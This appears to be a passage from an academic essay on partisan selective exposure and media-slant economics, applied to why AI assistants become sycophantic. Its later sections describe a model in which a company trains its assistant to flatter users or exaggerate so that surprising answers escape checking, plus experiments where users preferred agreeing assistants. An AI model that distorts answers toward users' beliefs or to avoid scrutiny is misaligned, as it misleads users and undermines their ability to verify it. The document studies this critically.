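Much of the division among families and neighbors is de facto exposure, since few people choose their relatives for their politics. Newer studies of online networks have the same problem. Tucker and Nagler (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, linked voter records covering 180 million Americans to Twitter accounts and compared how isolated each matched person was among fellow partisans online and where they lived. Twitter users tended to form politically similar networks, but they were less sorted online than where they lived. People have more control over whom they discuss politics with, and discussion partners are the most divided group in the table. An assistant that someone confides in may be more like a discussion partner than a newspaper.

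### Mixed diets and a one-sided minority

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that few people had extreme news diets. Someone who read only the *New York Times* website would have had a more liberal diet than 95 percent of online news readers, and someone who read only the Fox News site would have had a more conservative one than 99 percent. But heavy readers were more divided than light ones, so the index fell from 7.5 to about 5.3 when the researchers gave equal weight to each person instead of each visit.

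Visitors to extreme sites also visited mainstream ones. Visitors to the site of Rush Limbaugh, a conservative radio host, were more likely than typical online readers to have visited the *New York Times* site. Visitors to Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, were twice as likely to visit it in a given month as visitors to Yahoo! News. Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this by saying that people who care a lot about politics read more of everything. But these visits are weak evidence of open minds, because some of these readers may have been looking for something to attack, like the participants in the earlier experiments who studied the other side to beat it in a debate.

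In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Guess used individual browsing records from 2015 and 2016 to score each person's media diet from liberal to conservative. The distributions for Democrats and Republicans overlapped by nearly 65 percent in 2015 and roughly 50 percent in 2016, where 100 percent would mean they were identical. Most people in both parties had fairly moderate diets, and mainstream news sites and portals made up about a quarter of those diets. A small group of partisans produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to ideological sites.

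The concentration is clearest for false news. Brendan Nyhan and his coauthors estimated that about one in four Americans visited a fake news website in the weeks around the 2016 election. Almost 60% of those visits came from the 10% of people with the most conservative news diets. In *Relatively Few People Are Partisan News Consumers, but They're Influential*, Nyhan argues that few Americans live in echo chambers, but those who do have a disproportionate influence on politics.

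More Americans seem to be in one-sided news audiences on television than online. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) analyzed viewing and browsing between 2016 and 2019 in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*. They estimated that 17 percent of Americans were in partisan-segregated audiences through television, compared with about 4 percent online.

Some later estimates of online division are much higher than the one for 2009. *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, published in The Journal of Politics, found that online news consumption in 2016 was far more partisan than earlier studies had implied. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy calculated an isolation index of about 22 from browsing in 2018. But he also found no substantial change in a related measure between comScore's 2007–2008 and 2017–2018 panels,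 so differences in samples and methods may account for much of the apparent rise.

Both estimates are consistent with the laboratory results. In the two-site world, an index of 7.5 corresponds to 64 friendly visits in every 100, and an index of 22 to about 73. The average laboratory effect for politics, 0.46, corresponds to 70. The match is partly luck, because real diets also reflect habit and availability, and there are many more than two sites. But mixed diets don't show that the preference disappears outside the laboratory, since a moderate preference also produces them.

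### Seeking support without avoiding challenge

R. Kelly Garrett, a communication researcher, argued in two papers from 2009 that the debate had confused seeking support for one's views with avoiding challenges to them. In *Politically Motivated Reinforcement Seeking*, Garrett used a telephone survey of 1,510 Americans conducted before the 2004 presidential election. People who got political information online encountered more arguments for their own views, but no fewer for other views. Zuckerman (2010), in *the partisan internet and the wider world*, describes a related finding by John Horrigan, Paul Resnick and Garrett that internet users encountered a broader range of political arguments than non-users.

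In the other paper, *Echo chambers online?*, Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan news sites and recorded which stories they chose to read. Participants were somewhat more likely to open a story if they expected it to support their opinion, and only marginally less likely if they expected it to challenge their opinion. Garrett found no sign that they abandoned stories containing information they disagreed with. Since the participants already read partisan sites, one might have expected them to be less tolerant of opposing views than most people.

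People can be willing to read a challenge to their views without being persuaded by it. *An Approach for Measuring Partisan Segregation in Political Media Consumption* cites Garrett's work as evidence that partisans prefer friendly media and scrutinize opposing claims more. Garrett's results seem to conflict with those of Frimer and colleagues, whose participants mostly paid to avoid the other side, but those participants would otherwise have faced eight opposing statements in a row. A news reader meets one challenging story among many and can stop at any time, which is closer to using an assistant that agrees with most of what the user says and occasionally corrects them.

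### What Google showed and what people opened

Partisans may read different news because they choose it or because platforms show it to them. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, separated these two explanations. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results Google showed them. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which other sites they visited. Sample sizes varied by measure, from 262 to 333 people in 2018 and from 459 to 688 in 2020.

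They scored each news site from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the difference between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Search results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Strong partisans on both sides saw nearly the same news in their search results, and the small differences mostly reflected their demographics and what they had searched for. The gap between the two sides was more than three times as large in everything they read. It was still modest, given that Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart are 0.134 apart on the partisanship scale.

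The pattern also differed by party. After accounting for their searches, strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did, by 0.09 points in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not reliably differ from independents in the results they followed, although they visited more left-leaning news overall. As in the earlier browsing studies, a few people accounted for most of the extreme behavior. In both years, about 12 percent of participants made 90 percent of the visits to unreliable news sites.

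Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drove the one-sided reading. I would qualify this slightly for the last row of the table, because bookmarks, habits and links from friends also bring people to news sites, and a visit by habit is only partly a choice. The researchers also scored whole sites, so they could not distinguish people who read a newspaper's editorials from people who read its foreign coverage, and they collected data only from desktop computers. Still, people shown similar search results chose somewhat different items from them.

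### Experiments on Facebook feeds

Browsing records show what people read but not what they would have read if they had been offered something else. Levy tested this in early 2018 with 37,494 American Facebook users. At the end of a survey, one group received an offer to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, another received an offer for four conservative outlets, such as Fox News, and a control group received no offer. Subscribing was free and took one click, and participants received no reward for it. Facebook's algorithm then selected which of the outlets' posts to show, and participants could ignore them or unsubscribe.

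Of the people offered outlets on their own side, 59 percent subscribed to at least one, compared with 48 percent of those offered outlets on the other side. The odds ratio is 1.56, a weaker preference than the laboratory average of 1.92. The invitation may have increased subscriptions to opposing outlets, since it said that subscribing could expose people to new perspectives.

Data from software that about 1,800 participants installed show that, over two weeks, the offer of friendly outlets added 64 of their posts to the average participant's feed, while the offer of opposing outlets added only 31. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to those outlets. The offers also led to extra visits to the outlets' own websites, 2.72 for friendly outlets and 1.34 for opposing ones. That is about four extra visits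 per 100 extra posts in both cases. The ratio is rough because some visits did not come through Facebook, but it suggests that people clicked on opposing posts in their feeds about as readily as friendly ones.

Participants did not cancel out the change by cutting back on similar news elsewhere. Compared with the liberal offer, the conservative offer shifted the political leaning of all the news sites people visited by 14 percent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives. The effect shrank over time but was still detectable after 12 weeks.

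People's reading was much less balanced when they chose for themselves. Over two weeks, participants in the control group made an average of 13.21 visits to the outlets on their own side that they might have been offered, and 1.70 to those on the other side. The sample leaned liberal and the liberal list included the very popular *New York Times*, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, it shows that most news diets are mixed because liberals and conservatives mostly read the same mainstream sources, and only occasionally each other's partisan ones.

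People's reading was most divided when it came through pages they had chosen to follow. Levy calculated an isolation index of 14 for news sites people reached without Facebook, 18 for those they reached through friends' posts, and 43 for those they reached through pages they followed. In the two-site world, 43 corresponds to 83 friendly visits in every 100. Facebook's algorithm affected which posts people saw from the pages they followed, so their choices do not explain the whole figure. Still, many people who were willing to accept an opposing outlet when offered one had not looked for one themselves. This fits Garrett's view that people's desire for supporting views is stronger than their aversion to opposing ones.

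The effects on attitudes were small. Compared with friendly outlets, opposing outlets reduced hostility toward the other party. Among people who subscribed, the gap between their feelings toward the two parties narrowed by 0.96 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Among Americans, that gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016, depending on the sample. Levy found no effect on an index of twenty questions about political issues and figures.

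A larger intervention had no detectable effect on any of eight kinds of attitude, including hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to run an experiment on 23,377 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 election, they cut posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 53.7 percent of what the treatment group saw to 36.2 percent.

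Levy's experiment added news from the other side, while Meta's removed agreeable posts and let other content fill the space. Neither gives much support to the idea that a few months of agreeable reading, by itself, makes people's opinions more extreme. That matters for how much harm agreement does, but a company could still win customers by agreeing with them, even if their opinions didn't change.

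### Why people with a preference still read a mixture

Readers care about more than agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that most people want news that is timely, well written and entertaining. Good reporting is expensive to produce and cheap to distribute, so publishers have reason to spend the most on outlets that can attract a broad audience. In 2009, the four largest sites received more than half of all visits to online news, and the top 20 received nearly 80 percent. The isolation index was 6.2 among the ten largest sites and 21.3 among those outside the top 50. A reader who wanted perfect agreement could find it on a small site, but usually had to give up some quality.

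Many news stories also have no political side to take. Gentzkow and Shapiro imagine a site that covers a Florida hurricane and the Super Bowl from a neo-Nazi perspective. They knew of no such site, probably because few people would read it, and those few would want much the same hurricane coverage as everyone else.

Habit and convenience also affect what people read. Levy cites an experiment by Chen and Yang in which people given access to the uncensored internet did not start reading foreign news that their government had blocked. Levy attributes this to people mostly reading what their bookmarks, searches and feeds already show them. The same passivity explains why his participants, whose preferences had not changed, read opposing news once it appeared in their feeds and no longer took any effort to read.

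Some of these constraints are weaker for AI. In 2010, Gentzkow and Shapiro wrote that no computer program could take a story with a liberal slant and produce a conservative account of the same facts. A language model can now do this in seconds, at almost no cost. People who want an assistant to agree with them therefore don't have to switch to a small, low-quality product, because the largest one can agree with users who hold opposite political views.

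### What reading habits predict about choosing an assistant

If two assistants differed only in how much they agreed with people, more people would probably choose the agreeable one, and nothing in the media evidence suggests otherwise. But real assistants differ in other ways too, and news readers tolerated a lot of disagreement from sources they valued for other reasons. An assistant that was slightly more agreeable but noticeably worse at its job would probably gain few customers. Nearly half of Levy's participants accepted an outlet from the other side when doing so took one click, so a company might gain more by making its assistant the default on a phone than by making it flatter people.

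Reading was most one-sided when people chose which pages to follow. If they choose an assistant as deliberately, agreement could matter more. Someone who uses a single assistant also lacks the protection most heavy news readers had of reading many other things. But an assistant covers cooking, spreadsheets and tax forms as well as politics, and on most of those subjects people have few views to defend.

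The influence of the one-sided minority depends on how a company judges its models. Suppose a tenth of customers send half of all messages and want much more agreement than the rest. Their wishes get a tenth of the weight if the company judges a new model by the number of subscribers it keeps, but half if it uses total messages or ratings collected in proportion to use. In the second case, the company could make its assistant more agreeable even though most customers had no strong wish for it.

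The heaviest news readers chose a more one-sided mix of news, because people interested in politics tend to have strong opinions and read a lot. It is less clear that heavy users of AI assistants have a stronger preference for agreement. They include lonely people who talk to an assistant every evening and may want validation, but also programmers who use one all day and need working code.

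## Why competition can increase or reduce slant

Even if many users want an assistant that agrees with them, a company that offers one could lose them to a rival with better answers. Economists studied this problem for newspapers in the 2000s and reached opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about readers. Competition does not remove slant, and can increase it, if readers enjoy agreement for its own sake, but it can reduce slant if they want the truth and mistake agreement for accuracy.

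### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slant, because working out what really happened takes effort. An outlet has data d and reports n = d + s, where s is its slant. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets a benefit of

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

The term ū is the value of the news apart from its slant, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much he dislikes news that conflicts with his beliefs. In the model, φ represents the preference that psychologists found in the laboratory.

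An outlet whose readers all hold the same belief chooses the slant that gives them the largest benefit. Replacing n with d + s and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

−2χs − 2φ(d + s − b) = 0

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

The outlet therefore moves its report a fixed fraction of the way from the evidence toward what its readers believe. Suppose the evidence points to economic growth of 1 percent, readers expect 3 percent, and φ and χ both equal 1. The outlet reports 2 percent. Reporting the true 1 percent would reduce readers' benefit by 4 units, all from the conflict with their beliefs. Reporting 3 percent would also reduce it by 4, all from slant. Reporting 2 percent reduces it by 2. If readers cared three times as much about agreement as about slant, the outlet would report 2.5 percent.

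A monopolist chooses this slant because it can charge satisfied readers more. A second outlet chooses the same slant because readers would prefer its rival if it printed the true figure. The two therefore compete on price, which falls to zero in the model because printing another copy costs nothing. Adding more outlets changes neither the slant nor the price. If readers don't care about agreement (φ = 0), outlets report the evidence without slant, and competition again affects only the price. On subjects where readers share a belief, slant therefore depends on what readers want, not on the number of outlets. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest foreign affairs and crime as examples.

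### Why rivals move apart

Readers disagree about politics. Suppose their beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, the evidence is at 0, and φ and χ are still 1. A single outlet that sells to everyone slants toward the average belief, which is also 0, so its report matches the evidence. Two competing outlets slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief. Each moves its report halfway from the evidence to its target, so they report −0.75 and 0.75. Even the most conservative reader, at 1, gets more slant than he wants, because he would prefer a report of 0.5.

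The outlets do this because sellers of similar products have to undercut each other, while sellers of different products can charge more. In the example, each outlet charges 3 and sells to half the readers. If the left-wing outlet moved its slant to −1, its share would rise to 54 percent, but its price would fall to 2.71, and it would earn about 2 percent less. If it moved to −2, it could charge 3.21, but its share would fall to 46 percent, and it would again earn about 2 percent less.

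This result depends on readers valuing the news enough to buy a paper they find too extreme. If they would rather go without, the outlets move closer together. It also depends on outlets being free to set their prices. If the price were fixed at zero, an outlet that moved toward the center would gain readers without losing revenue per reader, so both outlets would do so. Many people use AI assistants for free, and a company can't use extreme positions to keep prices up for those users.

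Both competition and variety affect slant here. A single company that owned both outlets would give each audience a paper suited to its beliefs, but it would not slant either paper beyond the views of the most extreme readers, because it would have no rival to differentiate itself from.

Reading both of the same two slanted papers can make a person better informed. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that outlets slant by leaving facts out. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, a gloomy paper might report the new rate without the old one, which hides how small the rise was. A cheerful paper might report a rise of 0.2 percentage points and omit the rate. Someone who reads both can work out the old and new rates. If both papers were gloomy, the second would add only what the more slanted one had left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy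 more than competition does, because they give outlets a reason to omit different facts. But only people who read both sides benefit, and most partisans in the browsing studies read mainstream sources and few from the other side.

### Readers who want the truth

Readers may also favor agreeable news without enjoying it. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro 2005, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) models readers who want accurate information but cannot observe which outlets are accurate. They therefore judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible. This is reasonable. If a newspaper reported that a local dentist had cured cancer, most readers would trust the newspaper less.

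The model has two possible states of the world, one of which readers consider more likely. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that a minister accused of bribery is innocent. Half of outlets always know the truth and report it. The other half rely on tips that are right 90 percent of the time. The well-informed outlets report innocence in 80 percent of such cases. An ordinary outlet that honestly reported its tips would do so a little less often:

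0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A well-informed outlet is therefore slightly more likely than an ordinary one to report innocence. By Bayes' rule, a report of innocence raises the chance that the outlet is well informed from 50 percent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.74), or 52 percent. A report of guilt lowers it to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.26), or 43 percent. An ordinary outlet with a tip that the minister is guilty would damage its reputation by printing the tip.

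If readers never learn the truth, ordinary outlets suppress some tips about guilt, 23 percent of them in this example. They suppress just enough to report innocence 80 percent of the time, as the well-informed outlets do, because then neither report affects their reputation. Readers lose information, and the outlets gain nothing, because readers know the outlets do this. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that bias can arise in their model even when it leaves everyone worse off.

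Outlets have more reason to report honestly when later evidence can expose their errors. A tip indicating guilt is right 69 percent of the time, so an outlet that reports innocence instead will probably be wrong, and a trial may prove it. Well-informed outlets never make mistakes, so one exposed error reduces an outlet's reputation to zero, while a report that turns out to be right raises it to 53 percent. If readers learn the truth, following the tip rather than contradicting it therefore adds (0.69 − 0.31) × 0.53, or about 0.20, to the outlet's expected reputation. If they do not, contradicting the tip adds 0.52 − 0.43, or about 0.08. If profit rises in proportion to reputation, honesty is more profitable once the chance that readers learn the truth passes about 30 percent.

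Competition reduces bias in this model because rivals can supply the later evidence. For instance, if each rival had an independent 10 percent chance of proving what happened, one rival would not be enough to keep the outlet honest, but four would, because the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be 34 percent (1 − 0.9⁴). The rivals need separate owners, since one owner could keep the story out of all its papers.

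In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers who like a minister would not reward a rival outlet for exposing him. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model would, because they prefer agreement only as a way to guess at an outlet's quality. Both kinds of reader might use an AI assistant. For the second kind, the reputation model predicts less sycophancy about code, which users can test, than about questions nobody can settle.

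### When readers learn to trust the wrong sources

The optimistic result holds only if the truth comes out. On many political subjects, it never comes out in a form that both sides accept, so readers have to judge sources against their own reasoning. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show that readers can badly misjudge sources even if their reasoning is only slightly biased, because they treat it as unbiased.

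A simplified example with correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, shows why. Suppose a woman's own judgments about the news correlate 0.10 with the truth and 0.04 with the conservative position. One source is neutral, and its reports correlate 0.60 with the truth. Another is conservative, and its reports correlate 0.30 with the truth and 0.90 with the conservative position. If the truth itself favors neither side, her judgments correlate with each source by

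neutral source: 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060

conservative source: 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.066

She knows that her own judgment is poor, so she expects even a perfect source to match it by only 0.10. She divides each source's match by 0.10 and concludes that the conservative source is 0.66 accurate and the neutral one 0.60. She now trusts the conservative source more, although it is half as accurate as the neutral one. Her only mistake is assuming that her judgment has no political lean. The weaker her judgment, the more a small bias in it distorts her trust.

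Gentzkow and colleagues find that seeing a wide range of sources can help such readers, leave their trust unchanged, or make it worse. When the researchers let outlets choose their own bias, competition could increase both the bias and the disagreement among readers. Competition can therefore threaten accuracy even for people who don't enjoy agreement. Someone who carefully tests several assistants on subjects she knows a little about could choose the one that best reproduces her errors.

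### Do newspapers follow their readers?

All of these models predict that outlets lean toward what their customers believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this on 429 American daily newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). They identified 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more than the other's in 2005, then measured which party's language each newspaper's coverage resembled. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. The liberal *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax," while the conservative *Washington Times* used it 1.3 times as often.

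This index compares newspapers with one another rather than with the evidence, so it does not measure slant as Mullainathan and Shleifer use the term. A newspaper's position on the index, whether in the middle or at the edge, does not show whether its reporting is right.

Newspapers with more Republican language sold relatively better in zip codes that donated more to Republicans, even within the same market. From these sales figures, Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how each newspaper would lean if it cared only about profit. The estimated average was 0.460 on their index, and the actual average was 0.473, about a third of a standard deviation higher. They also estimated that a newspaper moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable position would lose about 18 percent of its profit before fixed costs. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

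Readers mattered much more than owners. Within states, the politics of a newspaper's market explained 22 percent of the variation in the index, while its owner explained 4 percent, which Gentzkow and Shapiro could not distinguish from zero. After accounting for location and how readers voted, they found that two newspapers with the same owner were barely more alike than two random ones. Political donations by owners and executives did not predict the index either. The index is crude, and Gentzkow and Shapiro think about 63 percent of its variation is probably noise, in which case readers could account for more than half of the real differences.

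The relationship between a newspaper's slant and its readers' politics was of similar size when the researchers predicted each market's politics from church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have influenced. This suggests that the relationship doesn't arise mainly because readers adopt their newspaper's politics. It probably doesn't arise just because local reporters share their neighbors' views, either. The salaries of reporters and editors come to perhaps 10 percent of profit before fixed costs, so giving up 18 percent of that profit would make sense only if reporters willing to write for the newspaper's readers cost nearly three times as much as local ones.

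This is good evidence that businesses adjust political language to suit their customers. It is much weaker evidence about competition, because only a handful of the newspapers had a rival in the same city, and Gentzkow and Shapiro treated them all as local monopolies. It also cannot show whether readers enjoyed being agreed with or took agreement as a sign of quality, because both would produce the same sales figures.

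### AI companies that want to look reliable

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows how an AI company could have a reason to make its model sycophantic even if users get no pleasure from agreement. Companies advertise their models on tasks the models do well, such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the model is as reliable on tax, and the company wants her to believe it is.

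In their setup, the answer to a question is a number, such as how many pounds a diet will take off. The user has an expectation μ₀ and some uncertainty around it, which follows a normal, or Gaussian, distribution with precision τ₀ (one divided by its variance). The model observes a signal s, which equals the truth plus random error with precision τ. An honest model combines the two:

honest answer = μ₀ + β(s − μ₀), where β = τ/(τ₀ + τ)

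When β is close to 1, the model relies almost entirely on its evidence, and when β is close to 0, it stays near the user's expectation. Cheng and Reshidi write β_H for the precision the company advertises (0.97 in their illustration) and β_L for the lower precision the model may have on the user's topic (0.3). If the user expects the diet to do nothing and the evidence points to 10 pounds, a model as good as advertised answers 9.7 pounds, while the weaker model's honest answer is 3 pounds.

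So a better model gives bolder answers, and a cautious answer suggests a weaker model. This is the opposite of the bribery example, where well-informed outlets confirmed readers' expectations more often than ordinary ones did. That example allows only two answers, so a source that makes errors contradicts the likelier one too often. Here the answer is an estimate on a scale, and weak evidence keeps it close to the user's initial belief.

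Let t be the distance between the user's expectation and the weaker model's honest answer, and r(t) the distance between her expectation and the answer it gives. The answer is sycophantic if |r(t)| < |t| and exaggerated if |r(t)| > |t|. In the diet example, an answer of 2 pounds would be sycophantic and an answer of 5 would be exaggerated. An answer of 3 is neither, even though the evidence pointed to 10, because the evidence is too weak to justify moving further from her expectation.

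The company chooses r when it trains the model, before any user asks a question. The user knows this policy but not whether the model is as good as advertised on her topic. She learns something about that from the answer, and more if she checks it, which reveals the truth. The company wants to keep her confidence, measured by the logarithm of the odds that the model is as good as advertised, as high as possible on average. Cheng and Reshidi show that this is the same as minimizing a loss with three parts:

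loss = D(Q‖P_H) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r(t) − t)²]/(2v_H)

Here α is the chance that the user checks a particular answer, E is an average over all the model's answers, and v_H is how widely the truth varies around an answer from a model as good as advertised.

The first part, D(Q‖P_H), measures how much the overall distribution of the model's answers differs from the advertised model's. Too many cautious answers reveal the weaker model even if nobody checks them. The second part comes from checks on a model that answers honestly. Its answers are further from the truth than the advertised model's would be, and each check adds D₀ on average. The third part is the additional amount a check adds when it catches an answer that the company has distorted.

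With precisions of 0.97 and 0.3, honest answers lower the log odds by only 0.24 on average if the user does not check. A check lowers them by a further 9.6, which divides the odds by more than 10,000, so a company might go to some trouble to avoid checks.

### Constant checking and checking surprises

Cheng and Reshidi prove that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however the user checks. A tiny distortion makes the model's answers look more like the advertised model's, and the penalty is even smaller because it depends on the square of the distortion. How the user checks determines whether the company exaggerates or flatters.

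Theorem 1 covers a user who checks every answer with the same probability. The company's best policy is then to multiply every honest answer's distance from her expectation by the same number, always greater than 1. In the diet example, the honest answer of 3 pounds becomes about 5.4 if she never checks, 3.6 if she checks a quarter of answers, and 3.2 if she checks them all. She is as likely to check an unsurprising answer as a surprising one, so the company cannot avoid scrutiny by agreeing with her. It can only imitate a better model, whose answers tend to be farther from her expectation. More checking reduces the exaggeration but does not remove the company's reason to exaggerate.

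Theorem 2 covers a user who accepts answers she expected and checks the ones that surprise her. Bold answers still make the model look better, but they now attract more checks. To combine the two effects, Cheng and Reshidi start with how often the advertised model would give each answer, then reduce the weight of answers that the user is likely to check. The result is the mix of answers the company would ideally like its model to give:

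weight of an answer = (how often the advertised model gives it) × e^(−D₀α)

If this ideal mix has more answers within some distance of the user's expectation than honest reporting would produce, every optimal policy is sycophantic at least some of the time. In one example, the chance of a check is zero for an answer that matches the user's expectation and rises quickly toward a quarter as answers become more surprising. An answer with a one-in-four chance of a check then gets only about 9 percent of the weight it would otherwise have. The company's best policy is to be sycophantic for about 85 percent of the model's assessments. It exaggerates the rest because, once an answer is surprising enough, making it more surprising hardly raises the chance of a check.

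Theorem 3 shows that the problem spreads as the advertised standard improves. For any fixed range of assessments where surprise increases checking, there is a level of advertised precision above which every optimal policy is sycophantic throughout the range. When that precision is close to perfect, the company chooses the answer y that minimizes

α(|y|) × (v_L + (y − t)²)

where v_L is how widely the truth varies around the weaker model's honest answer. Suppose v_L is 0.7, the honest answer is 1 unit from the user's expectation, and she checks 10 percent of answers that match her expectation plus another 10 percent for each unit of surprise. The honest answer gives a loss of 0.20 × 0.7, or 0.140. Moving it to 0.79 lowers the chance of a check to 0.179 and gives a loss of 0.133. The company therefore has the model tell her about four fifths of what it found.

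In this model, sycophancy disappears as the assistant's precision on the user's topic approaches the level the company advertises. It also becomes rare when the assistant has almost no information about the topic. Honest answers would then all be so close to the user's expectation that they would reveal the assistant's low precision, so the company exaggerates them. This could help explain why sycophancy differs between subjects, which a general reward for agreement would not explain by itself.

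Cheng and Reshidi prove their result for a hypothetical company and do not test whether real companies behave this way. Their least certain assumption is that the company knows how users check answers and trains its model accordingly. The assumption that users check surprising answers more closely is more plausible, since people in the experiments on memory and attitudes also scrutinized arguments against their views. However, surprising information can be welcome. A patient who expects bad test results would be surprised by good ones, but might not ask for a second opinion.

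The model also has only one company, and competition appears only as that company's reason for wanting to look reliable. A second assistant would make checking easier, since the user could put the same question to both. Both companies would have less to gain from distortion if she did this for every answer, but if she did it only when an answer surprised her, easy access to a rival could make flattery more profitable. In the bribery example, by contrast, rivals published their evidence whether or not readers found the first story surprising.

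### One slant for many readers, or one for each user

An assistant, unlike a newspaper, can write a different version for each user. Each user is then an audience with a single belief, so Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula for like-minded readers applies to each one separately. The table compares the newspaper and assistant cases using the earlier example, in which beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1, the evidence is at 0, and readers dislike slant and disagreement equally.

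| | Average slant | Average displeasure (slant plus disagreement) | Average slant left after comparing two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outlet for everyone | 0 | 0.33 | No second source |
| Two rival outlets | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Assistants that fit each user | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Fitted assistants slant less on average than the rival outlets because moderate users get moderate answers and no company gains by going further than a user wants. The single outlet is the most accurate, partly because the evidence in this example happens to match the average belief.

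Users are also happiest with answers fitted to them, which gives a company a reason to supply such answers whether or not it has rivals. As with like-minded newspaper readers, a monopolist and competing companies would all choose the same slant, and competition would lower the price. In this version of the model, competition makes a company that refuses to flatter less likely to survive, but it does not lead companies to flatter more and more. Without competition, the company that refuses would still lose money, because users would pay less for its assistant.

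Two newspapers with opposite audiences omit different facts, so a reader can use one to correct the other. The main disadvantage of assistants, shown in the last column, is that two that have fitted their answers to the same user omit the same facts, so the second answer confirms the first. Mullainathan and Shleifer's reassuring conclusion about diverse audiences doesn't apply here, because users with different beliefs get different answers and each user sees only the ones made for him.

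Some of the forces that limit slant in newspapers are weaker for AI assistants because conversations are private. A newspaper that flatters conservatives risks its reputation with liberal readers, who see the same page, but an assistant can confirm each side's beliefs separately. Rivals can also read a newspaper and expose its mistakes, but they cannot read other people's conversations with an assistant, although researchers can test it by asking the same question with opposite hints. Users may also not notice slant when they have no other version to compare it with. If that reduced their dislike of slant to a quarter of their dislike of disagreement, the company would move the assistant's answers 80 percent of the way from the evidence to the user's belief, instead of halfway. However, users who expect flattery may discount it, as they do in the model in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy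 and Decisions* (2026).

An assistant also has to know what a user believes before it can fit an answer to those beliefs. People often reveal their beliefs in how they phrase a question, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more evidence of them. But many questions contain no hint, and an assistant that guesses wrong gives an answer that is both slanted and unwelcome.

An assistant also answers many questions that don't involve opinions, such as those about spreadsheets or travel plans. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, its general usefulness belongs in ū, which is the same for both newspapers but varies between assistants. In the example above, fitted answers are worth 0.17 more to the average user than honest ones. If he has a view on the subject of only one question in ten, that advantage shrinks to an average of 0.017 per question. An honest assistant would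 keep him if its general usefulness were higher by more than that.

This protects an honest company only while it has the better product. Among equally capable assistants, the one that flatters users still has a small advantage, and a company doesn't have to flatter them on every subject to get it. It could train its assistant to be strict about code but agreeable about politics and family quarrels. How practical that is depends partly on whether a model can learn to agree with users on some subjects without becoming less accurate on others.

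## Experiments in which users preferred the agreeing assistant

Researchers can cheaply create two versions of an AI assistant that differ only in how much they agree with the user, whereas newspaper readers seldom see two versions of a story that differ only in this way. The researchers give one copy of a model hidden instructions to support whatever the user says, give another copy instructions to object or stay neutral, and compare how people react. Four research teams did this in 2025 and 2026, using conversations about personal problems or politics, and all four found that people preferred the agreeing assistant.

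### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. The voters had blamed the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants, who did not know how the forum had voted, read a reply that either sided with the writer or matched the voters' verdict.

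In the third experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. The assistant had hidden instructions to treat the person's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher participants rated the agreeing replies. They used a 1 to 7 scale for quality and for how likely they were to use the source again for similar questions, and a 0 to 7 scale for trust. Performance trust is confidence that the adviser is capable and reliable, and moral trust is confidence in its honesty and goodwill.

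| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Willingness to return | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

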